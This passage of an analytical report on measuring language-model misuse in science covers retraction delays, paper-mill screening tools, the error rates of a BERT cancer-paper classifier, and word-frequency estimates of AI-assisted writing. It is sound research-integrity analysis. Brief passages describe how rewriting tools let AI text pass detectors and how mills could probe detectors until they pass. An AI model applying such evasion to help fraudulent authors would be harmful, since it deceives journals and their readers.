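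Survival analysis is a more flexible version of this method. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) uses it to measure how long Wikipedia articles keep citing retracted papers without a warning. Many citations were still uncorrected when the study ended in October 2024. Leaving them out would make corrections look faster than they are, so the analysis includes them as right-censored cases, meaning that each lasted at least as long as the time observed. The same approach could work for papers flagged for tortured phrases, because the full list of flagged papers is known, including those not retracted. It is harder to apply to retractions in general, since nobody has a list of all the papers that publishers will one day retract.

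All these methods assume that publishers will treat recent papers as they treated older ones. Suppose publishers have become faster, and 60% of eventual retractions now arrive within two years. The 300 observed retractions then imply a total of 500, but an analyst who still divided by 0.3 would get 1,000. If earlier years had also ended with 500, the analyst would report that fraud had doubled since the arrival of language models, when only the speed of enforcement had changed. If investigators instead fall behind and only 15% of retractions arrive within two years, the same 300 imply a total of 2,000, and dividing by 0.3 would give half the correct number.

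Enforcement has probably changed since 2022. Publishers have adopted new screening tools, COPE has widened the grounds for retraction, and Hindawi and IEEE have each retracted more than a thousand papers in a short time. An August 2026 estimate of how fast IEEE would work through Abalkina's list, based on the 66 retractions by then, would have been badly wrong by November.

Retracting papers in batches also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. If 300 retractions were independent events, the ordinary margin of error would be about 11% either way. If they came from three investigations of 100 papers each, the effective number of observations would be closer to three, and one investigation more or fewer would change the count by a third.

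An analyst can reduce some of these problems by leaving out mass retractions and comparing papers at the same age, for instance by counting the papers from 2019 and from 2024 that publishers retracted within two years of publication. Papers from one year may still have received more scrutiny than papers from the other. It would be better for one team to investigate random samples from both years to the same standard. This would also find fraudulent papers that publishers never retract, which a correction for retraction delays can't do because it only estimates how many papers will eventually be retracted.

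### What the notices reveal about AI

Researchers studying misuse uplift want to know which retractions involve language models, and the reason codes in retraction records seem to offer a quick way to find out. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) reports that about a third listed computer-generated text as a reason, which might suggest that some 5,000 retractions were due to AI.

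The category can also include nonsense from early paper generators and phrases from text spinners, so it would be a mistake to attribute every retraction in it to a language model. Even a notice that names a language model may be wrong, as was one that Sage had to correct. Filtering by publication date would remove some of these cases, but it would not identify the tool used for a paper from 2024.

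A search of the database for AI-related retractions could also easily mix papers about AI with papers written by AI. Zhou and colleagues found that publishers had retracted about 35% of papers on "AI-enhanced learning", nearly 300 times the average rate. These papers are about AI in education, and their retraction rate doesn't show whether AI wrote them.

The codes must also miss many papers that language models wrote. If a mill uses a chatbot for the text and a fake reviewer to get it accepted, the journal may discover only the fake reviewer and cite only peer review in its notice. About seven in ten notices in Sokolov's records cite problems with peer review. Researchers can instead search the text of retracted papers for wording typical of language models, which doesn't depend on what the publisher disclosed. COPE now accepts undisclosed use of AI as grounds for retraction, so AI-related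 notices could increase simply because editors have started to enforce a new rule.

### How well notices identify fraud

Publishers are often reluctant to state that someone committed fraud, and many retraction notices give almost no explanation. Oppenlaender found that 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions carry a code for limited or no information. Authorship sales are especially hard to establish because, as Sokolov points out, they take place in private and publishers usually cite only what they can prove. Direct authorship misconduct, the category that includes these sales, made up less than 2% of Sokolov's records, even though a journalist running an experiment in Estonia secured a place on a finished paper in only 20 days, with $800 and a few WhatsApp messages.

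That figure predates IEEE's October batch, in which every notice states that the paper may have been sold. If the database's staff code these 1,417 papers as authorship misconduct and Sokolov adds them to the sample, that category's share would rise from under 2% to roughly 10%, even with no increase in sales.

Markowitz tried to separate fraud from other reasons for retraction by using language models to read the notices. The study combined the Retraction Watch Database with two other sources and found 43,261 papers retracted from 2013 to 2025, but only 16,663 had a notice that could be coded. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 each classified every one of these notices as fraud, not fraud or unclear. Their labels differed on 297 notices, and a third model was used to resolve those. In total, 1,540 papers were classified as retracted for fraud, or 9% of those with a codable notice.

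The models agreed almost perfectly, but this shows only that they read the notices in the same way. If a publisher describes a fabricated paper as having "unreliable results", two careful readers may both miss the fraud. Markowitz also defined fraud narrowly, as fabricated, falsified or manipulated data, so plagiarism and authorship problems did not count. A paper copied from someone else and disguised with a text spinner would not be classed as fraud, nor would a genuine study with a purchased author. The 9% is a reasonable figure for the share of notices that openly describe data fraud, but it is almost certainly far too low as an estimate of how many retractions involve paper mills or other deliberate deception.

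When a retraction notice is uninformative, the paper's wording isn't a reliable way to identify fraud. Markowitz compared 800 fraudulent papers with 800 unretracted ones from the same journals and years. A classifier using more than 100 linguistic features told them apart 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It correctly identified 75% of the fraudulent papers and 68% of the unretracted ones. If 10% of the papers it screened were fraudulent, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

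### What happens before correction

While a fraudulent paper remains uncorrected, other people use it. The Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network was a scheme for selling authorship that presented itself as an international group of scientists. It was active mainly from 2019 to 2022 and came to light in March 2022, after a researcher complained on Twitter that one of its papers was plagiarised. *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026) traced 120 publications that named the network. They had appeared in 56 journals from 12 publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, and other works had cited them 7,042 times. By late 2025, more than three years after the scheme became public, publishers had retracted three papers connected with it.

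A larger study followed in August 2026. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, examined nearly 2,000 publications connected with the network and looked for citations outside the research literature:

| Cited in | Publications | Share of about 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 480 | 24% |
| Policy documents | 57 | 3% |
| Clinical guidelines | 12 | 0.6% |

McIntosh concludes that questionable research is as likely as other literature to influence policy and medical guidance. Of 278 authors McIntosh traced, over 90% kept publishing after exposure, and 23% had links to a grant.

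Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes each of the 2,000 papers as having an author who listed the network as an affiliation, but the earlier study's search for the network's name had found only about 140 publications. The larger set may therefore include other work by the same authors, some of it genuine. A citation also doesn't show that a document relied on the paper. Patents often cite papers as background, and a guideline may mention a study only to reject it. Still, the 12 guidelines matter if even one of them recommends a treatment because of invented results.

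In medicine, fabricated trials usually do damage through meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials to get a more precise estimate. Suppose a drug has no effect in three genuine trials with 600 patients in total, but appears to cut deaths by 10 percentage points in a fabricated trial with 400 patients. If researchers weight the trials by size, the pooled result is a reduction of 4 percentage points. A doctor who reads the meta-analysis sees a benefit apparently based on 1,000 patients. Fabricated trials can have a large influence because whoever fabricates them can invent both a large sample and a strong effect.

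A 2025 study in *The BMJ* traced retracted trials through systematic reviews to clinical guidelines. It found 157 affected guidelines, according to AusDoc's *Retracted studies ‘contaminate’ 157 clinical practice guidelines, BMJ study finds*. The researchers warn that each retracted study may influence three systematic reviews, and each of those reviews three guidelines. One retracted trial could therefore affect nine guidelines, or fewer if some of the reviews inform the same guidelines. After a retraction, someone still has to notice it, recalculate each pooled result without the trial, and revise the guidelines that relied on it.

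## Screening for paper mills: from flagged manuscripts to a rate of fraud

Retractions come months or years after a fraudulent paper is published. Publishers also try to catch fraud when a manuscript arrives, and data from that stage come closer to the amount of misuse people attempt, because published papers include only the attempts that succeeded. If mills submit twice as many manuscripts and journals accept half as large a share, the number of fraudulent papers published stays the same. A count of submissions would show the doubling, and would show it before peer review is finished.

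Attempts can far outnumber recorded cases. In *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature*, Jegadeesan (2025) writes that the publisher's prevention team identified over 83,000 paper-mill papers in two years. Springer Nature's *Research Integrity* page lists 2,923 retractions for all reasons in 2024 and 1,462 in 2025. Most of the retracted papers had been published at least a year earlier.

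Submission counts can overstate attempts because the same manuscript may be counted several times. Notman, a science writer, reports in *Chemistry World* that mills often send a paper to several journals at once, and that publishers estimate about half of all duplicate submissions come from mills. If a mill writes 1,000 papers and needs an average of two submissions to place each one, it makes 2,000 submissions. If stricter screening raises that average to four, the count doubles to 4,000, even though the mill has written no more papers.

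### What publishers check

Most journals have used plagiarism software for years. Newer text tools search for tortured phrases and machine-generated nonsense. Image tools look for duplicated or altered pictures. Springer Nature's SnappShot, for example, examines gels and blots, the images of separated proteins or DNA that many biology papers use as evidence.

Other checks examine the people rather than the science. Software tests whether an author's affiliation and email domain are real, and looks up the author's earlier papers and retractions. It also checks the reference list for nonexistent or retracted works, irrelevant citations, and suspiciously many citations to one group. The STM Integrity Hub can compare manuscripts under consideration at different publishers. Previously, an editor usually could not tell that a competitor was considering the same paper.

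One publisher described in STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) repeats its checks when authors revise a manuscript and again just before acceptance. These repeat checks can reveal problems that only appear after submission, such as peer review that was not substantive or an important change made during revision.

Few of these signals identify the tool used to write a manuscript. If a publisher treats tortured phrases as a sign of AI, as Sage did in its retraction notice, its count of AI cases will include manuscripts written with text spinners.

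### How the systems combine signals

No single sign proves that a manuscript came from a mill, so publishers need a rule for combining several signs. The Integrity Hub runs tools from publishers and outside companies, each of which looks for a different pattern. It mostly leaves the rule to the publishers, who each decide what to do with the results.

Graf (2025), in *Harnessing technology to strengthen research integrity*, explains that Springer Nature withdraws a manuscript from consideration if its tools find a significant number of tortured phrases. If they find several irrelevant references, the manuscript goes to manual review instead. The company says a person verifies the decisions from its automated checks.

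In March 2024 Wiley announced a pilot of its Papermill Detection service, which Sage and IEEE had helped to refine. The service has six tools, which, according to iSchools' *The Paper Mill Tool in Action*, look for:

- similarity to known paper-mill papers
- tortured phrases and other problematic passages
- irregular publishing patterns among the authors
- doubtful researcher identities
- signs of generative AI
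- a poor fit between the manuscript and the journal

Papermill Alarm, from the London company Clear Skies, produces a combined score, using network analysis, a method borrowed from bank fraud detection, to find connections between the results of separate checks. One unusual email address may be harmless, but the same address pattern across dozens of manuscripts with overlapping references is more suspicious. Editors see a colour-coded alert showing how closely a manuscript resembles known paper mill products, according to Aries Systems' *Papermill Alarm + Editorial Manager*.

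The rule for combining flags can matter as much as the tools. Suppose a publisher uses 20 tools, each of which wrongly flags 1% of genuine manuscripts, and their errors are independent. About 18% of genuine manuscripts will get at least one flag (1 − 0.99²⁰), but fewer than 2% will get two or more. With 15 tools, about 14% would get at least one. A publisher that investigates every flagged manuscript would therefore investigate more of them after going from 15 tools to 20, even if the submissions stayed the same. The exact figures would differ in practice because real errors overlap. Several tools may flag the same manuscript for unusual English, for example.

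### What the published figures show

The organisations publish some totals, but they count different things.

| System and date | Manuscripts | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley pilot, March 2024 | 10,000 a month | 1,000–1,300 flagged | 10–13% |
| Wiley pilot, March 2024 | 10,000 a month | 600–1,000 rejected | 6–10% |
| Springer Nature, two years to November 2025 | about 5 million | over 83,000 identified | about 1.6% |
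| STM Integrity Hub, September 2025 | 125,000 a month | about 1,000 intercepted | 0.8% |
| STM Integrity Hub, June 2026 | 200,000 a month | about 1,000 intercepted | 0.5% |

The Wiley figures cover more than 270 journals and come from Journalology's *Detecting paper mills*, which quotes Retraction Watch. The Springer Nature denominator is an estimate based on the company's totals of 2.3 million submissions in 2024 and 3.1 million in 2025.

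A flag is a suspicion, while an interception follows a publisher's decision, and the publishers using the Hub may set very different thresholds. The 20-fold difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show that Wiley's journals attract 20 times as much fraud as the Hub's. The journals also differ. An earlier analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers found that between 2% and 46% were suspect, depending on the journal, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

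The Hub's figures also make a poor time series. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024) reports that the Hub was screening just over 20,000 manuscripts a month in May 2024. Between the summaries that STM (2025) and STM (2026) published, the number of publishers using it rose from over 35 to over 50, and the number of tools from 15 to 20. The share of manuscripts intercepted fell by more than a third. Mills may have been submitting fewer manuscripts, but the share would also fall if the new publishers received few mill submissions or had not yet begun to act on the results. STM may also not have updated the number of interceptions, since its June 2026 summary still gives September 2025 as the date of its data.

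None of the organisations publishes a sensitivity or specificity with these totals. Clear Skies comes closest. Its founder, Day, reported that Papermill Alarm detected signals in 98.9% of the papers Hindawi had retracted over 12 months. This figure measures sensitivity only on fraud that someone had already caught. Estimating prevalence also requires the share of genuine papers that the tool flags, because a detector that flagged every manuscript would catch 100% of the retracted papers.

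### The BMJ cancer study

Scancar and colleagues' detector for paper-mill papers in cancer research, described in *The BMJ* in January 2026, has published error rates. It screens published papers, so it can't measure attempts at fraud, but it shows what can be inferred from the share of papers flagged when the error rates are at least partly known.

The team started with 2,202 cancer papers that publishers had retracted and Retraction Watch had tagged as paper-mill products. They added an equal number of controls, papers they presumed to be genuine. These came mainly from Sweden, Finland, Norway and Taiwan, where the database recorded almost no paper-mill retractions, and from four prestigious journals, including *Cell*. They trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, to distinguish the two groups. The classifier scores each sentence of a title and abstract and averages the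 scores. The team set the threshold for flagging a paper to keep false alarms low.

They held back 551 of these papers for a first test. The second test used 3,094 suspected mill papers that image sleuths had identified, along with 3,100 new controls.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Mill papers flagged | 239 of 276 | 2,698 of 3,094 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 87% |
| Controls left unflagged | 263 of 275 | 3,073 of 3,100 |
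| Specificity | 96% | 99% |

The team then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and the classifier flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% by the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and fell slightly over the next two years. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share exceeded 10% in 2022.

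Scancar and colleagues warn against reading 9.87% as the share of cancer papers that came from mills. A flag means only that a title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. Researchers cannot tell why the classifier flags one paper and not another, and it may flag a genuine paper because a mill copied it. The control papers are only a proxy for genuine research, because nobody verified each one.

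### Correcting for detector error

A flagged share mixes fraudulent papers that the detector recognised with genuine papers that it flagged by mistake:

*flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)*

Multiplying out the second term and collecting everything that contains prevalence gives:

*flagged share = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

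Prevalence is then:

*prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

The numerator is the share of papers flagged minus the share that would be flagged if every paper were genuine. The denominator is the difference between the detector's flagging rates for fraudulent and genuine papers. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

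With the error rates from the first test, the estimate is (0.0987 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0587 / 0.83, or 7.1%, which is about 187,000 papers. With the specificity of 99% from the second test, it is 0.0887 / 0.86, or 10.3%, which is about 273,000 papers. Raising the specificity by three percentage points therefore raises the estimate by about 86,000 papers.

If the specificity were 90%, the numerator would be 0.0987 + 0.90 − 1, or −0.0013, and the estimated prevalence would be just below zero. A detector that wrongly flags a tenth of genuine papers would produce about 264,700 flags in a cancer literature with no fraud, about 3,500 more than the classifier produced. Wiley's flagged share of 10–13% has the same weakness, because nobody outside the company knows the specificity behind it.

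The study's confidence interval, 9.83% to 9.90%, does not include this uncertainty. It reflects only how precisely the team measured the flagged share, and it is narrow because they screened 2.6 million papers. The first test wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls, and with so few errors the margin of error for specificity runs from roughly 92.5% to 97.5%. Those two values give prevalences of 3% and 9%.

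The classifier's true specificity can't be as low as 90% everywhere. It flagged only 2% of papers with a first author in the United States, so even if all of those flags were wrong, its specificity there would be about 98%. Specificity is harder to bound for papers from Chinese institutions. The classifier flagged 36% of them, and they account for 177,907 of the flags, more than two thirds. The corrected prevalence for China is about 40% if specificity is 99%, and 24% if it is 80%. Even the lower figure would be alarming, but we can't tell from the study which is closer to the truth, because its training controls included just 101 papers from Chinese institutions, all from the four prestigious journals. A routine paper from a provincial hospital may look much more like a mill product than a paper in *Cell* does.

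The classifier's misses are limited evidence that it does not over-flag Chinese papers. China accounted for 90% of the mill papers it failed to flag, compared with 47% of all the papers in the two tests, which Scancar and colleagues say does not suggest systematic over-flagging. But half of the test papers were controls, and if few of those were Chinese, China must have accounted for around 90% of the mill papers too. The classifier would then have missed Chinese mill papers about as often as others, which does not show how often it flags genuine Chinese research. A random sample of ordinary Chinese cancer papers, checked by hand, would be much better evidence.

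### Fraud that the classifier misses

A classifier trained on retracted papers learns to recognize papers similar to those already caught. The retracted papers used for training came most often from Wiley, mainly through Hindawi, and many concerned fashionable topics such as microRNAs, short molecules that help to control genes. A mill that worked in another field, wrote each abstract from scratch or avoided the journals under investigation would contribute little or nothing to the training data. The study also left out clinical trials and review articles, because mills probably use different templates for them.

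The second test partly addresses this, because sleuths had found those papers through their images, while the classifier used only text. The team also tested the classifier on 873 papers that other researchers had reported for wrong genetic sequences or misidentified cell lines, and it flagged 72% of them. Some of these papers may contain honest mistakes, so 72% isn't a true sensitivity. The result still shows that the classifier can pick up problems that people discovered by other means, although the test included only papers whose problems someone had already discovered.

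Lower sensitivity raises the corrected estimate of prevalence. If the classifier catches only 60% of mill papers overall, and its specificity is 99%, the estimate is 0.0887 / 0.59, or 15%, instead of 10.3%. False alarms make fraud look more common than it is, while missed mill papers make it look rarer, so the raw figure of 9.87% could be close to the truth only if these errors cancel.

Other estimates are lower. Day told Notman that around one paper in 50 has patterns suggesting a mill, and an earlier estimate cited in the *BMJ* study put the share in biology and medicine at 3%. These estimates cover wider fields and use different methods, so they don't contradict a higher rate in cancer research.

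### Growth before ChatGPT

Almost all of the rise in flagged cancer papers predates ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, after most papers published that year had gone through review. If the flags even roughly track paper mill output, the mills greatly increased their output without chatbots, apparently by using templates with interchangeable genes and diseases.

Some of the growth may be an artefact. The training papers mostly date from 2013 to 2023, so the classifier may miss older mills' templates and undercount their papers in the early 2000s. Its false alarms may also have become more common as honest researchers took up the topics that mills favour. The correction suggests that the false-alarm rate did change over time. With a flagged share of 1% and a specificity of 96%, it gives an impossible prevalence of about −4%, so the classifier must have raised fewer false alarms on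 early papers than in the first test. For false alarms to explain the whole rise, however, its error rate on genuine papers would have had to grow from at most 1% to about 15%.

Even if part of the curve is wrong, an analyst who attributed all current paper-mill output to language models would badly overstate misuse uplift. But the early growth doesn't show that chatbots have added little since 2022. If the flagged share stayed at 15% and specificity at 99%, but new, machine-written templates reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 87% to 60%, prevalence would have risen from 16% to 24%. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure sensitivity again on mill papers from 2024 or later, and publishers have had little time to retract those.

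### The dispute over secrecy

Publishers and toolmakers keep the details of their detectors secret so that mills cannot adapt to them. Scancar and colleagues withhold their trained model and code for the same reason, although their training data are public. Pellegrina and Helmy (2025) report evidence for this concern in *AI for scientific integrity*. They had a chatbot write ten abstracts, and two public detectors of AI text recognised nine each. After a rewriting tool altered the abstracts, one detector confidently classified nine as human and the other found no AI text in any of them.

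That experiment required no knowledge of how the detectors worked. Anyone who can see a detector's result can keep rewriting until the text passes, so hiding results from authors may matter more than hiding the code. Even then, a mill that submits hundreds of manuscripts can compare those that journals reject within days with those that go to review, so secrecy probably slows adaptation more than it prevents it.

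It also causes problems for the people who use the tools. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, Zimmer and Bousquet (2026), the current and former editors of a pharmacology journal, describe receiving an alert that a manuscript has a high risk of coming from a mill, with little information to help them judge it. Their journal rejects 10–15% of submissions for "ethical concerns" before any other evaluation. An editor who doesn't know how often the alert is wrong can't tell how many of the rejected authors were honest, and authors can't respond to a suspicion they haven't been told about.

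The main problem for anyone measuring misuse is that flag counts from different years aren't comparable. STM describes one publisher that feeds the results of investigations back to its technology team, which then builds new checks. This is sensible for catching fraud, but it makes this year's detector different from last year's. If flags rise by 30%, an outsider cannot tell whether mills sent more manuscripts or the software improved.

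The Problematic Paper Screener, by contrast, has a public list of tortured phrases, which had grown to more than 7,500 by September 2025. Outsiders can therefore repeat its searches and dispute its results, but a careful mill could also use the list to remove those phrases from its manuscripts. The Screener still finds thousands of papers, perhaps because many people who use a free text spinner have never heard of the list, but it may not catch professional mills that know it well.

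Publishers also keep some information secret because privacy and competition law restrict what they can share, and because publicity about an unfinished investigation can harm authors who turn out to be innocent. These are good reasons to withhold names and manuscripts, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals and error rates, which identify nobody and give a mill little help in rewriting an abstract.

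Several proposals would let outsiders see how well the detectors work without publishing the detectors. Pellegrina and Helmy call for shared benchmarks, open datasets and agreed procedures for validating integrity tools. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, want tools with documented error rates, and screening capacity that poorer institutions can share. However, mills could use an open dataset to practise evading detection. An independent body could avoid this by keeping the test papers private, running each company's detector on them and publishing only the sensitivity and specificity. The papers would have to include recent fraud and ordinary manuscripts from many countries, or the results would have the same gaps as the *BMJ* study.

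To compare years, publishers could also freeze a version of their detector, as researchers could freeze the Screener's list, and run it on each year's submissions alongside the current version. They would still have to retest its sensitivity as mills changed their methods. Clear Skies already offers a dashboard, Oversight, that tracks alerts over time and compares journals with industry trends, according to Silverchair, which is adding the dashboard to its submission system. So some of the necessary data exist, but mainly for paying customers, who would also need to know when the detector had changed.

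## Wording that reveals a language model

To find out whether an author used a language model, researchers look for wording that models produce much more often than people do. Tortured phrases don't show this because they point to text spinners, and neither does the cancer classifier that Scancar and colleagues built, which flags papers that resemble known paper mill products.

### Chatbot phrases left in by accident

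The most obvious trace is chatbot conversation that an author copied along with the text. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports that a paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, an Elsevier journal, contained the words "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Other papers include "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, or a disclaimer that begins "as an AI language model".

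Academ-AI, a collection run by the researcher Alex Glynn, documents journal articles, conference papers and textbooks that seem to contain undeclared AI text. It includes them mainly because they contain phrasing peculiar to chatbots. Glynn analysed the first 768 cases and found that many came from highly respected publishers. The cases seemed more common in journals with high citation rates and high publication fees, though such journals may simply have more readers to notice them. Publishers had corrected very few of the papers, and the corrections were often inadequate.

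The 768 cases are a minimum, because a paper is counted only if the author pastes the text without reading it, the co-authors, reviewers and editor all miss the phrase, and an outsider then spots it. Anyone who reads a draft once before submitting it will usually delete the phrase, so these cases are better evidence of carelessness than of how many people use chatbots.

Automated searches for these phrases also return false positives. Scientific American searched four databases for "as of my last knowledge update" and found one match from 2020 and 136 from 2022. But ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so it probably didn't produce most of those matches unless the databases misdated them. The search also couldn't exclude studies of language models, which may quote the phrase legitimately.

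### Words that became too common

Most people who use a chatbot leave less obvious traces in their choice of words. Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, searched for words that chatbots favour, such as "intricate" and "commendable", and estimated that at least 60,000 papers from 2023, slightly more than 1% of the total, may have involved a language model.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, turned this into a systematic method. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, they calculated how often each word appeared in 2021 and 2022 and extended the line to 2024. They skipped 2023 because chatbots might already have affected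 it. The surplus is then:

*excess = observed share of abstracts with the word − expected share*

The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If language models caused the whole excess, at least 5.2% of abstracts were processed with a model. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but it is a rare word, so its excess in percentage points was much smaller.

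The result is a lower bound because a model can edit an abstract without using the word being counted. Kobak and colleagues raised the bound by counting abstracts with at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, which implies at least 200,000 papers a year. It is reassuring that the two figures agree closely, but both rely on a line fitted to only two years of data.

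Scientific vocabulary changes for other reasons too, but the change in 2024 was unusual. During the pandemic, the words that suddenly became common were almost all about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 they were almost all stylistic, and most were verbs. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) compared such stylistic words with older alternatives. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Scopus papers with "delve" in the title, abstract or keywords rose by 1,360%, while the share with "investigate" rose by 9%.

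The words also began to appear together. In 2022, about 7% of the full-text papers that contained "delve" also contained "underscore", and by 2024 the figure was 59%. Some of this increase was inevitable because "underscore" had become common, appearing in about 20% of all papers. But 59% is about three times that, as one would expect if the words came from the same source.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

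The newest figures come from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who analysed 1.19 million open-access papers from PubMed Central. They projected each word's frequency from five years of data instead of two, and they also tightened the bound:

*lower bound = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)*

In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, 17 points more than the 33% predicted by the earlier trend. A model could have added "these" only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the bound is 17/67, or 25%.

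The team then used groups of words large enough that nearly every model-edited paper should contain at least one of the words, so the lower bound becomes an estimate of the true share. For full papers, the estimate was 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. In passages of equal length from December 2025, it was 68% for discussion sections but only 32% for methods sections.

The 89% estimate is less certain than its standard error of 3 points suggests. When almost every paper contains one of the words, a small error in the expected share changes the estimate a lot. In the study's comparison of countries, 95% of papers from 2025 contained a word from the chosen group, and the reported estimate of 68% implies an expected share of about 84%. If people's own habits had pushed the expected share up to 88%, the estimate would fall to 7/12, or 58%. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their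 procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within 2 points. However, they treated the human word frequencies as known, so the simulation didn't test the projection from earlier years.

The formula also assumes that people who adopt models would otherwise have used these words as often as everyone else. Suppose half of all authors never used a certain word, but now use a model that always inserts it. The other half use no model and include the word in 50% of their papers, as before. The word's overall frequency rises from 25% to 75%, and the formula gives 50/75, or 67%, although only half the authors use a model. The real data probably have a milder version of this problem. In 2022, 79% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained one of the words, compared with 92% from English-speaking countries. Authors in the non-English-speaking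 countries have since adopted models faster.

Holzwarth and colleagues cite some independent support from a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing. The true figure for late 2025 could be well below 89%, but most biomedical authors were probably using a model by then.

### Finding the mixture that fits best

The excess-word method never needs a sample of model-written text. Mixture estimation does, and in return it can estimate how much of the text came from a model, as well as how many papers contain some. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, treat a large body of papers as a blend of human and model-written sentences. If α is the share of model-written sentences, then for any word:

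*observed share = (1 − α) × share in human sentences + α × share in model sentences*

Rearranging gives:

*α = (observed share − human share) / (model share − human share)*

This is the same correction used to estimate the prevalence of paper-mill papers from the share flagged. Here the word is the detector, its frequency in model text is the sensitivity, and its frequency in human text is the false-alarm rate.

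Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of model sentences. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a set of papers, α is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. Another word may suggest 17% or 24%, so the method has to combine the evidence from all of them. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, set out the steps. They count how often each word occurs in known human and known model sentences, and use the counts to calculate how probable each new sentence would be from either source. They then choose the α that makes the whole set of sentences most probable, by maximising:

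*Σ log[(1 − α) × P(sentence if human) + α × P(sentence if model)]*

The method sums over all the sentences without deciding who wrote each one, so it can work on large collections even when single sentences are ambiguous.

Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing known amounts of model text into papers from 2022, before ChatGPT. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. For September 2024, they estimated that models had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the Nature group of journals. The smaller figures are probably somewhat too high, because the method gave 3.4% for the Nature journals in November 2022, when there should have been almost no model text to find. An error of that size would account for more than a third of the later estimate.

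A more serious weakness is that researchers who generate the sample text have to guess how authors use models. In the example above, suppose authors' real instructions produce "pivotal" in only 6% of sentences instead of 11%. The estimate for the same papers is then (3 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 40%, double the first answer. Holzwarth and colleagues point to a real case in which two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18% and 35%.

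The main estimates also count different things:

| Study | Text | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | 2024 | at least 13.5% of abstracts |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PubMed Central abstracts | 2024 | 31% of abstracts |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PubMed Central full papers | 2024 | 52% of papers |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | PubMed Central full papers | December 2025 | 89% of papers |
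| Liang and colleagues | Computer science preprint abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences |

The share of sentences written with a model will usually be much lower than the share of papers that used one. If 60% of papers used a model for a third of their sentences, the share of sentences would be 20%. The methods also respond to different kinds of help. Liang and colleagues aimed to measure substantial changes rather than corrections to spelling and grammar, and Zheng and colleagues report that proofreading raises the mixture estimate only slightly. Marker words can reveal a light edit if the edit adds one.

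### Screening single manuscripts

Publishers need to assess particular manuscripts, so they use detectors that score each text separately. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports the results when the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran one on manuscripts submitted to its ten journals from 2021 to 2024. The tool came from Pangram Labs, a New York company, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

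In 2024 the detector flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments. False alarms are unlikely to have inflated the abstract figure much. Among 18,467 manuscripts submitted before October 2022, the detector flagged only 40 abstracts, or 0.22%. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false alarms.

A detector of model text can be tested for false alarms on papers from before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any authors had a capable chatbot. Paper-mill detectors can't be tested this way, because nobody has a large set of papers known to be free of mill products. The test doesn't show how much model text the detector misses, and a false-alarm rate measured on papers from 2021 may be too low for authors who have since picked up a chatbot's style.

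The detector also can't distinguish a fully generated text from one that the author wrote and a model then translated or edited. A researcher who used a model to translate an honest abstract from Japanese could get the same score as someone who invented their study.

### Use and misuse

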